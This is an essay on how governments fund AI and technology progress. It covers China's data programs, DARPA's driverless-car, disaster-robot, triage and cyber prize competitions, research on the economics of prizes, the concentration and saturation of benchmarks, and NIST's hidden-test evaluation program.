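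So far there is little evidence of results. The agency has published lists of model projects, and the first, in 2025, had 104 entries. One was a dataset for inspecting power stations, according to the Jiangsu government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset Cases* (2025). Such lists do not show whether the projects would have happened without state support.

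The most detailed outside assessment is less favorable. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), written by staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress and tends to see China as a rival, reports that datasets on China's state-run data exchanges are often duplicates or of poor quality. Technology companies are reluctant to share data they consider a competitive advantage, and most data is still traded privately. In June 2026, China also stopped approving new securities backed by data, partly because the data was unlikely to earn much money.

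Chinese officials seem aware of the quality problem. At a meeting reported by People's Daily in November 2026, they said AI companies now ask whether data is the right kind, whether it is good enough and whether there is enough of it, rather than whether it exists.

Robotics may be the best place to look for an effect, because robots need records of physical movement that developers cannot simply download. The USCC staff describe state-funded centres where people train robots in Beijing, Shanghai and other places. Researchers could also study the labelling pilots in much the same way as the police contracts, by comparing AI firms in the first seven cities with firms in the 32 that joined later. They would have to account for the government's preference for cities with strong technology industries, which might have grown faster anyway.

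## Prize competitions and the driverless car

DARPA has tried to develop robot vehicles both by hiring contractors and by offering prizes for winning races. In the 1980s, its contractors built an experimental vehicle that never reached the army. It held races in 2004, 2005 and 2007, and participants later built some of the first driverless taxis. But computers had improved enormously between the two efforts, so the prizes explain only part of the difference in results.

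### What a prize pays for

Under a contract, the sponsor picks a supplier beforehand and pays for the work as it proceeds, even if the result disappoints. With a prize, the sponsor pays only if somebody reaches the goal, so the entrants carry most of the risk. The sponsor also doesn't have to guess who will succeed, so it can let in people it has never heard of. DARPA (2014) describes the 2004 race as its first major attempt to use a prize to reach people outside its usual group of defence contractors.

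For most entrants, the prize money alone makes this a bad deal. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of winning $2 million and will spend $500,000 on its vehicle. Its expected winnings are 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000, so it needs at least $400,000 of value from somewhere else. In general, a team that cares only about the average outcome should enter if

$$B \geq C - pV$$

where $V$ is the prize, $p$ the chance of winning, $C$ the cost, and $B$ everything else the team gains. A team that dislikes risk needs a larger $B$. The 5% is fairly realistic, since 23 vehicles started the 2005 race and an equal chance for each would have been worth about $87,000.

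Part of the missing value comes from sponsors. Stanford University's 2005 team had support from a Volkswagen research laboratory, a venture capital firm, the software company Android and the drinks company Red Bull, according to its technical paper, which DARPA (2006) included in a report to Congress. Sponsors got publicity and contact with talented engineers. Many entrants also worked on the vehicles in their spare time. DARPA counted more than 1,000 people on the 43 semifinalist teams.

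Contracts can attract private money too. According to the Good Science Project, McDonnell Aircraft and Lockheed each agreed in the 1980s to pay half the cost of developing an electronic assistant for pilots, in the hope of winning a much larger fighter contract. Companies seem to invest their own money when they see a chance of a later sale, whether the sponsor offers a prize or a contract.

Prize competitions also cost more than the prize money. DARPA spent about $7.8 million organising the 2005 race, nearly four times the prize.

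### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's first big attempt at a driverless vehicle was one of three military applications it used to sell its Strategic Computing program to Congress in 1983. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed politicians would pay for computing research only if they could see its use, such as sending an unmanned scout across a minefield. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought it foolish to promise particular machines when research was so unpredictable. According to the Good Science Project, Cooper won the argument, and work on the applications began at about the same time as the research they relied on.

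The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and universities including Carnegie Mellon and Maryland worked on software to find the road in camera images. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. Two years later it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows and changing light still caused it to make errors. DARPA wound the project down at the end of the decade.

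The contracts did produce people who knew how to build such vehicles. At Carnegie Mellon, DARPA money helped pay for Navlab, a series of self-driving vehicles. In 1995 two of the university's researchers crossed the United States in a Navlab minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. William Whittaker, who had worked on Navlab, later led Carnegie Mellon's racing team. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's, had taught at Carnegie Mellon. DARPA barred teams from spending federal money on the first two races, but they could still use what they had learned from earlier federally funded work.

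### Two races across the desert

Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA found only a few existing research groups, which were working on very hard problems with programs that needed a great deal of computing. Their vehicles moved very slowly, and the researchers assumed that faster chips would eventually solve this. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains that the agency wanted vehicles that could average 15 to 20 miles an hour over a long distance. The race was therefore meant to change the direction of research as well as speed it up, since a team could no longer do well by solving one difficult vision problem with a very slow vehicle.

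| Race | Task | Prizes | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert in under 10 hours | $1 million | 13 | 0 |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert in under 10 hours | $2 million | 23 | 5, four of them in time |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles in mock city traffic in under 6 hours | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | 11 | 6 |

The first race went badly. Of 106 applicants, 15 qualified, and two of those withdrew before the start. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle got farthest, traveling 7.4 miles before it left the road on a mountain bend and got stuck on an embankment. Another vehicle could not get past a rock the size of a football. A third repeatedly misidentified bushes as obstacles and backed away from them. A high school's vehicle hit a wall in the starting area.

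DARPA declared the first race a success, although no team won the million-dollar prize. Much of its evidence was publicity, including more than 450 television segments in the United States, and more than 200 emails in three weeks asking about the next race. This shows interest rather than technical progress, but 195 teams applied for the second race, 160 of them new.

DARPA's staff watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams and tested 43 vehicles on a speedway to choose the 23 starters. They closed the area around the desert route to teams more than two months before the race and revealed the route two hours before the start. The route was in effect withheld test data, because teams could not prepare their vehicles for its specific bends. DARPA also published every team's technical paper so that competitors could learn from each other, as participants did at its speech workshops.

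Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle. By DARPA's count, 22 of the 23 starters went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the 2004 route crossed a steep ridge within the first seven miles, while the 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and reached its worst mountain pass only near the end. Even so, four vehicles completed the 2005 route in time, whereas 19 months earlier no vehicle had completed a tenth of that year's route.

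The main technical change was in software. DARPA noted that all the 2005 vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing at a fairly high speed, and Stanford had started with an ordinary Volkswagen. Stanley's lasers could identify safe ground only close to the car, which wasn't far enough for fast driving. Its software learned from the camera what that safe ground looked like, then searched the rest of the picture for more of it. The car labelled its own training data this way as it drove. Stanford also had a working prototype by December 2004, and a testing group separate from the programmers tested it over many hundreds of miles.

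Team DAD, from Morgan Hill in California, finished twelfth in 2005 but produced one of the most important inventions, a rotating lidar that used 64 lasers to measure distances in every direction. The team had relied on a pair of cameras in 2004. Its 2005 vehicle covered only 26 miles, and a contract officer choosing suppliers by results might have passed over the team, but other racers could see the sensor's value.

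### A race in traffic, with grants

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on a disused air force base in California. Vehicles had to obey traffic laws, merge, park and take their turn at junctions while sharing the roads with other robots and human-driven cars. They had to track moving cars on all sides, whereas desert racers could concentrate on the ground ahead. Team DAD's founders had begun selling their lidar through their company, Velodyne, and five of the six finishers used it.

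About 150 DARPA officials judged the Urban Challenge with the California driver's handbook in hand, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Carnegie Mellon won, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech.

This time DARPA also gave development money to some of the teams. *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, by Princeton's student team PAVE, reports that eleven teams received grants of up to $1 million each, while everyone else could enter at their own expense. The grants could have cost as much as $11 million, three times the prizes. Congress had also let DARPA's power to pay prizes lapse, and for a while the winners could expect only trophies. Princeton's students wondered how many teams would drop out. DARPA did pay cash in the end, so the competition did not test how many teams would compete without it, but many had kept preparing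 while the money was in doubt.

The Urban Challenge combined contracts with prizes, as did DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge for software security. Grants help teams that can't find sponsors, but they reduce a prize's advantage because the agency again has to guess who deserves the money.

Entrants with more money generally did better. Make's *Cars Without Drivers* (2008) describes teams ranging from five or six tinkerers with a modified family car to universities and companies with millions of dollars. Even the cheap cars drove respectably, but the three prizes went to well-supported university teams.

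### From the races to driverless taxis

Google, which had sponsored entrants in 2007, started its own driverless car project in 2009, led by Thrun. He brought in several of his Stanford colleagues, as well as Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in the desert races. The project became Waymo in 2016. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov had worked on Stanford's 2007 car. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Bryan Salesky, another member of the Carnegie Mellon team, co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022.

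Google's early vehicles also used a technique from Stanford's Urban Challenge entry. They located themselves by comparing readings from a Velodyne rotating lidar on the roof with a detailed map.

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, thirteen years after the last race. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Baidu and other companies have also sold driverless rides in several Chinese cities. Driverless taxis now work as a commercial service, but still only in selected areas.

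DARPA set up the races with military supply convoys in mind, but taxi passengers benefited first. Oshkosh, the truck maker whose vehicle finished fifth in 2005, transferred its technology to an unmanned supply truck within months. But the Marine Corps did not award its first production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles, worth $20 million, until June 2026, according to Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*. People who learn to solve a task chosen by a sponsor will tend to go where the customers are.

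### How much sooner did driverless cars arrive?

DARPA credits the races with creating a mindset and a research community that made fleets of autonomous cars a near certainty a decade later. The careers of Google's first engineers support at least the claim about the community. In 2004 the agency also doubted there would be much progress without the race unless the government made a substantial new investment. But an organiser is likely to judge its own event favourably, and there was plenty of progress before 2004.

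Much of the early work on driverless cars took place in Germany. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues at the military university in Munich got a van to drive itself at 96 kilometres an hour on an empty motorway. In 1995 their Mercedes travelled from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly under its own control, at up to 175 kilometres an hour. Prometheus, a large European research program, funded their work through ordinary grants and contracts. Ten years before Stanley won the DARPA Grand Challenge, Europe was at least as advanced as the United States.

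Europe had the cars, the researchers and a strong car industry, but the first big commercial projects developed in California and Pittsburgh. This is probably the best argument that the races mattered, since they brought together competing teams that had solved the whole problem and showed their work to Silicon Valley's investors. However, California also had Google, which could pay for years of research without any sales, and no European company had both the money and the interest to do the same. Google might have started such a project without the races and hired from Munich and Carnegie Mellon.

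Regardless of the prizes, driverless taxis had to wait for faster chips, cheaper sensors and the deep learning methods that transformed image recognition after 2012. So the races probably brought forward the start of serious private investment by several years and commercial service by rather less, though nobody has a good way to measure either effect.

### Robots for disasters

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when radiation kept workers from releasing hydrogen from the overheated reactors, DARPA organised the Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could do such work. At the finals in California in June 2015, the robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall and climb stairs. People operated them remotely, and DARPA interrupted the radio link to reward teams for making their robots more independent.

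The Korean university KAIST won $2 million and a team from Florida won $1 million, according to the Associated Press' *Disaster-response robot nets SKorean team $2m prize*. KAIST's robot could kneel and roll on wheels in its legs, so it walked only when it had to. Many of the other robots fell over. The rules rewarded finished tasks, so KAIST's design was a sensible way to win, but it did little to solve the general problem of walking.

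Private investment also followed this contest at first. In 2013 Google bought Boston Dynamics, which had built robots for several of the teams, and the Japanese company that won the contest's trial round. Google sold Boston Dynamics in 2017 and closed the Japanese company in 2018. Humanoid robots have since attracted huge investment, but most of it came years later, after advances in machine learning that owed little to the contest. In October 2026 the US Army was still running a competition to explore how it could use humanoids (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*).

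The market is the most likely reason for the difference between the two contests, since both had clear tasks, large prizes and plenty of press coverage. Hundreds of millions of people already pay for cars and taxis, and a car company could sell part of the technology early as driver assistance. Few organisations buy robots for nuclear accidents, and those that do seldom need them.

### The Triage Challenge in 2026

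DARPA's latest large robot contest is about triage, which means quickly sorting injured people by how urgently they need care. In the final, held in Texas in November 2026, drones and ground robots searched the scene of a simulated tornado at an open-air market, with 54 simulated casualties in collapsed buildings, basements and cars. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots, won $1.5 million, according to Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*.

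The scoring is much more elaborate than that of a race. Teams first passed separate tests for finding casualties, judging quickly who was badly hurt, identifying injuries and, optionally, measuring vital signs. They earned more points for finding casualties early and lost points for false alarms. The qualifiers then worked with human medics. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights for this last stage: 25% for the machines' speed and accuracy in finding casualties, 25% for their speed and accuracy in assessing them, 20% for the share of badly injured people whom the medics treated in time, and 30% for evacuation decisions.

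DARPA gave teams 15 extra points if their machines worked autonomously at least 60% of the time. If those points count on the same 100-point scale, they are worth as much as raising the score for finding casualties from 20% to 80%. DARPA was evidently willing to accept somewhat worse triage to get more autonomous machines. A hospital buying such a system might prefer better triage, even if the machines were less autonomous.

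As in 2007, DARPA paid some teams in advance and let others enter at their own expense. Only self-funded teams could win prizes in the first two years, but all qualified teams could win them in the final. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* allows a rough comparison of the two groups. A DARPA-funded team won the robot contest in both 2024 and 2025. In a parallel contest for algorithms that predict which patients need life-saving treatment, self-funded teams took the first three places in 2024, and the winner scored twice as high as the top DARPA-funded team. One of those three, MSAI, was listed as DARPA-funded by 2025 and won that year's algorithm contest.

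The numbers are small, but they are consistent with entrants weighing the cost of entering against the possible prize. Developing an algorithm takes little beyond the developers' time, so outsiders can afford to try, whereas a fleet of robots costs far more, which gives teams with a grant an advantage. The case of MSAI also shows that a prize can help DARPA find people to fund, which may be worth more to the agency than the winning program.

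### What economists know about prizes

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) examines the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. Sponsors usually choose fields that are already promising, which makes prizes look more effective than they are. The society, however, often set its prize categories by strict rotation, so it would offer a prize for ploughs when their turn came, whether or not ploughs were fashionable. The study found that prizes greatly increased the number of entries and also improved the quality of patents, and that medals had a larger effect than money. Inventors moving over from other work could not explain the increase.

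This is some of the best evidence of additionality for any kind of prize. It is also consistent with entrants' incentives, because a medal from the society helped a manufacturer sell machines. But farm machinery was already a commercial product, so the result may not extend to technology that has no market yet.

Adding entrants to a contest can make the results worse. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani analysed 9,661 software contests in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011) and found that competitors tried less hard when they faced more rivals, because each had a lower chance of winning. But each rival also added another chance of an unusually good solution. The first effect was stronger when it was fairly clear how to solve the problem, and the second was stronger when it wasn't. DARPA's open races suited a problem no one knew how to solve, but a sponsor with a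 routine job would do better to invite a few competitors or sign a contract.

*Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the main survey of prize contests across the US government. It counted 814 federal contests from 2010 to 2020, with about $243 million in prizes, or roughly 0.02% of what the government spent on research and development. Only 71 of the contests concerned AI, and they offered $21 million, an average of about $300,000 each. These totals are too low because the government's archive leaves out some contests. The AI total for 2016 is $133,000, although the survey also puts the prize money for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended that year, at about $9 million.

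They conclude that contests work better when the prize reflects the effort required, when the government can quickly buy a good entry, and when the contest connects entrants with other researchers and companies. A large prize isn't always necessary. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, offered $20,000 for software that finds unacceptable terms in licence agreements, and licensed three solutions. The evidence is mostly a handful of contests that the sponsoring agencies considered useful, with no comparison to similar problems that had no contest. Agencies can use it for ideas about how to run a prize, but not to estimate how much prizes add.

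The Pentagon now applies the advice about purchases on a much larger scale. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that after the second round of a drone contest in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the successful companies. The order matters far more to those companies than any prize, much as it would under an advance purchase commitment.

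Prizes can fail in several ways. Entrants may be unable to raise the money, as happened with the private Google Lunar XPRIZE, which offered $30 million for landing a robot on the Moon and expired in 2018 without a winner. The winning solution may be one the sponsor can't use. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for a better way to predict film ratings but never adopted the full winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Contests also waste effort, because many entrants solve the same problems separately. If all 23 starters in 2005 had spent $500,000 each, the total would have been $11.5 million, much of it spent on duplicated work.

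A sponsor must also be able to recognise success. Anyone could see whether a car had crossed the desert. Crawford and Wulkan want more federal contests on AI safety and on whether people can understand and trust AI systems, but they admit that the measurements in these areas are "somewhat abstract". They suggest starting with contests for written proposals and paying in stages as an idea matures. Expert judges would then have to decide which ideas look promising, as they do when awarding grants.

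## How benchmarks narrow research and lose their meaning

Once a sponsor has published a dataset, other people decide what to do with it. The US Census Bureau, for example, wanted to read handwritten forms, and researchers turned its data into a general test of learning algorithms. Researchers can concentrate on a few popular benchmarks, neglect methods that score badly on them, and keep raising scores after higher scores have stopped helping with the original problem.

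### From census forms to MNIST

In the late 1980s the Census Bureau asked NIST to help create a dataset for comparing programs that read handwriting, according to Wagstaff (2025) in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*. For a test after the 1990 census, the two agencies sent 29 groups in North America and Europe a set of labelled characters, then a second set for testing. All but three groups returned answers for NIST to score. In *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) warned buyers that the test covered only one step, recognising separate characters, and advised them to try any system on their own data.

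Christopher Burges, who co-wrote that report, was one of MNIST's three creators. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) dates the dataset's creation to 1994, four years before its release. Its creators shrank the images and left out the record of who had written each digit. The dataset was small and convenient, but it lacked a clue that a census clerk would use. One person usually writes all the digits of a number, so a clear 9 in the middle helps the clerk decide whether the last digit is a 9 or a 5.

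Yadav and Bottou later recovered the writers' identities, and Wagstaff used them to assemble 10,000 ZIP codes (US postal codes), each from one person's digits. A neural network that misread 0.83% of single digits got 3% of the ZIP codes wrong. In half of those cases its answer was another valid ZIP code, so checking it against a list of valid codes would not have caught the mistake. The network was the best program overall, but in part of Colorado and Wyoming its error rate was about five percentage points higher than an older method's, a difference that the MNIST score does not show.

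### PASCAL and ImageNet

The European Union funded a research network called PASCAL, which paid for a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes how the organisers labelled new images every year and withheld the test answers until the contest ended. Entrants' programs had to decide whether a picture contained a certain kind of object and where it was. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reports that the organisers also released standard scoring software and that by 2012 they had added tasks such as recognising what people were doing.

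ImageNet was much larger, with about 1.3 million labelled images in the version used for its best-known contest. University researchers built it and paid online workers to label the images. No agency set its task, and it is harder to establish how much of the money was public. The contest ran from 2010 to 2017, according to Hardt and Recht.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor. Koch and Peterson (2024) explain in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that its design was nearly identical to that of LeCun's LeNet from 1989, an ancestor of the networks that led the MNIST ranking in 1999. But AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and its creators trained it on graphics chips made for video games. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that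 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun later called AlexNet the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. Hinton had helped to build it, but few people dispute their assessment.

### More papers on fewer datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. They took their records from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to data. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

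$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers on the task used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses per dataset. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If a task has two datasets, and researchers use one 16 times and the other 4 times, the coefficient is 0.6.

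That was also the median in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. The rise was weaker for language tasks, where only some versions of the analysis found that concentration had increased.

Researchers were still creating new datasets, but others often ignored them and borrowed established ones from other tasks. In half of the tasks, at least 58% of papers used data made for a different task. Only 7.5% of image-generation papers used a dataset made for that purpose. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

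Some concentration is useful, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers can compare results only if they use the same data. Their catalogue relied on volunteers and had limited coverage of papers from before 2015. But the findings suggest that funding a dataset seldom brings much influence, while the few that become widely used can spread well beyond their original task. One of those few was IARPA's IJB-A, which was among the eight datasets that researchers used most for face recognition. Four of the eight had no funders other than companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

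### Deep learning and the methods it displaced

Koch and Peterson examined whether benchmarks also narrowed the choice of methods. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences for terms associated with five approaches. From 1993 until about 2012, several approaches competed. Research on neural networks surged in 2013, while the number of papers on the other approaches stayed flat, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, comparing it to a farm that grows one very productive crop.

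Some researchers argue that benchmarks helped to narrow AI research. Once researchers needed a record score to publish in the best places, the safest plan was to make a small improvement to the current best system. Neural networks also gained more than other methods from extra data and faster chips, so researchers could keep raising scores by making them bigger. Other qualities then mattered less, such as how well a method learned from little data. Papers in the 1990s often showed this with a chart of accuracy against the number of training examples, but tables of final accuracy have since largely replaced those charts.

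The evidence that research narrowed is stronger than the evidence that benchmarks caused it. According to Koch and Peterson, the field had used benchmarks for about 25 years before 2012, while decision trees, probabilistic models and neural networks were each popular at different times. Benchmarks alone evidently did not produce a monoculture. The monoculture appeared when one method could use far more data and computing power, and when companies that had both began hiring its leading researchers. Koch and Peterson acknowledge these causes, and they do not claim that the field would have learned more without the monoculture. Many researchers may also have switched to neural networks because they worked better.

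### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

Many benchmarks average the scores on several tasks, and the choice of tasks can determine which system looks best. Suppose system A scores 90, 80 and 60 on three tasks, and system B scores 80, 80 and 75. B has the higher average, 78.3 against 76.7. If the organisers had left out the third task, A would have won, 85 to 80.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) show in *The Benchmark Lottery* that this happens with real benchmarks. They re-ranked more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, using every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different rankings of the top three. Many of the models were variations on one design, so their scores were presumably close, and small changes could easily reorder them.

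The choice of tasks can also favour a family of methods. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, an earlier set, required a system to relate two pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues point out that such tasks suit the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and that other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged different designs. Reviewers then came to expect GLUE results from almost every paper about language models. A public sponsor that chooses tasks purely for their practical value could also favour one method without meaning to.

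### How an unpopular method can win

*Position* (2026), a paper on how the field judges research, argues that machine learning researchers should value ideas above small leaderboard gains. But that requires researchers to agree on which ideas are good, and AI researchers were bad at this before they had benchmarks. Koch and Peterson describe the early field as rival camps with no accepted way to settle their disagreements. DARPA's speech tests let researchers demonstrate the value of statistical methods, which some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering".

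ImageNet did the same for neural networks, which had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s because they were hard to train. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks that without striking results on a benchmark everyone understood, the field might have taken many more years to accept it.

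Benchmarks have both opened the field to outsiders and narrowed it. They help an unpopular method if it can already beat the leaders, but do little for one that needs years of work to catch up with rivals that researchers have already spent years tuning. A sponsor that wants a variety of methods could fund less developed methods for a while before testing them against the leaders, or hold a second contest with a different goal, as NIST did when it rewarded fast speech recognisers as well as accurate ones.

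### When a higher score stops meaning progress

Researchers tend to improve whatever the metric measures. MNIST tests recognition of single digits, so it gave them no reason to work on multi-digit numbers, which the Census Bureau and the post office needed to read. Flaws in the data also matter more as scores approach the maximum. About 6% of the images in one standard ImageNet test set have wrong labels, according to work that Dehghani and colleagues cite, and correcting such labels can change the ranking of systems with similar scores.

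A system can also find a shortcut. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a system has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers later found that the people who wrote the examples had left clues in their wording, so a program could often guess the answer from one sentence alone. By then SNLI was close to compulsory for research on this problem. A high score could mean a system understood how the sentences were related, or only that it had learned the writers' habits.

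Repeated use of the same test data is less harmful than people once feared. MNIST's creators had prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000. A version of LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the public images and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. Other systems also did slightly worse on the reconstructed images, but their ranking hardly changed.

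The ranking held because every system was tested on the same images. Suppose one program misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. If the first misreads 40 digits that the second gets right, and the second misreads 10 that the first gets right, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Yadav and Bottou calculated that this conclusion would hold even if it were one of about 4,500 such comparisons. The exact error rates are much less reliable than the ranking.

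Contamination is more dangerous, because it can also change how models rank. The programs in that study had learned only from MNIST's training images. Today's language models learn from huge collections of web pages, some of which may contain test questions and answers. If one developer's data includes them and another's does not, the first model may score higher without being any better. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet. It concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". It was easier for benchmarks to work with public test sets when developers chose their training data by hand.

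Benchmarks now saturate quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, requires a system to work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it came out in March 2026, humans could solve all the environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

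The gap between the two November results shows how much a score can depend on the test setup. Such rapid progress is also a problem for public agencies, whose programs usually run for years. If an agency spends two years designing a benchmark, models could master the task before the first test.

Some researchers have proposed benchmarks that get harder as models improve, because people keep collecting examples that the latest models get wrong. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that its researchers have proved progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

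### NIST's hidden tests

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, aims to prevent contamination by keeping the test data secret. Organisations submit unpublished data along with a task, and learn how well the best models do on it. Developers submit their models and learn how they compare with others. Taking part is voluntary. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), it tests the models in the order they arrive, in a closed environment, and publishes each model's name, scores and margin of uncertainty.

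This puts the advice of the 1992 handwriting report into practice, since an organisation can see how models perform on its own data without running the test itself. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the model receives text and an image in each of the first three tasks and answers in text.

| Task | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that can trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily |
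| Checking differences between a person's DNA and a reference genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | A cost that combines missed events and false alarms |

The program started with results from only one model, and the overview lists only "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025, without scores. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but in the first phase it will accept very few new ones and choose them partly by how easy they are to add. It is therefore too early to judge whether the program affects what developers build.

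Secrecy solves only some of the problems. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that people should not expect similar results on new data and tasks. Hidden data can contain shortcuts and wrong labels, as public data can. Outsiders found the flaws in SNLI and ImageNet because they could inspect the data, but only NIST and the data's owner can inspect the data used in AITE. Developers who submit many versions of a model could also use the scores to learn which changes help on the hidden test. A secret test can become saturated too, and a developer can skip one on which its model would do badly.

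Developers also cannot train on hidden data, whereas DARPA supplied training data for its speech tests. A developer whose model does badly on quantum dots in NIST's test has to find its own examples. The new program may therefore measure models more reliably than a public benchmark could, but it does less to help developers build what the sponsor wants.

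## A prize for finding and repairing software flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is probably the closest test so far of a public prize for a protective AI ability. Teams built systems that found security flaws in widely used software and repaired them without human help. Repairing a flaw, which mainly helps defenders, earned three times as many points as finding one, which also helps attackers.

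A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or take over a computer. Defenders must find the mistake, correct the code with a patch, and get users to install the new version. Much of the world's software relies on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The people who look after these programs, called maintainers, often have little money or time for security.

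### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA had already held a contest for automated security in 2016. In the final, seven computer systems attacked and defended specially written programs for almost ten hours, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The winner, Mayhem, earned $2 million for ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon.

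*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), by ForAllSecure's chief executive, describes the rules. A system scored when its attacks worked against rivals' programs, and it had to protect its own programs without breaking or slowing them. If a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, it could be better to leave the flaw in place. DARPA gave each patch to the other teams, which could copy it or look for a way around it. The contest therefore advanced attack and defence together, which Bostrom would consider roughly neutral for security.

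Mayhem then came last of 15 teams in a contest against human hackers, though it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days. DARPA had invested about $55 million in the Cyber Grand Challenge, according to eWeek. CyberScoop reported that the Pentagon bought Mayhem's technology under a seven-figure contract. A $45 million contract to test software in weapon systems followed, according to C4ISRNET (2020). Brumley's group had worked on such tools for years before the challenge, so DARPA found a supplier and perhaps sped up its work, but did not start the research.

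### Points for repair

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The prizes totaled $29.5 million, according to DARPA (2024). Of 42 entrants, seven reached the final and received $2 million each. The top three finalists then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credit for their language models to be used in the final.

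The teams worked on real programs, unlike in 2016. The semifinal used five, including the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The final used 24 open-source projects, among them curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic and has almost five million lines of code. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old ones but written afresh to avoid contamination. The systems then ran on their own for about 143 hours.

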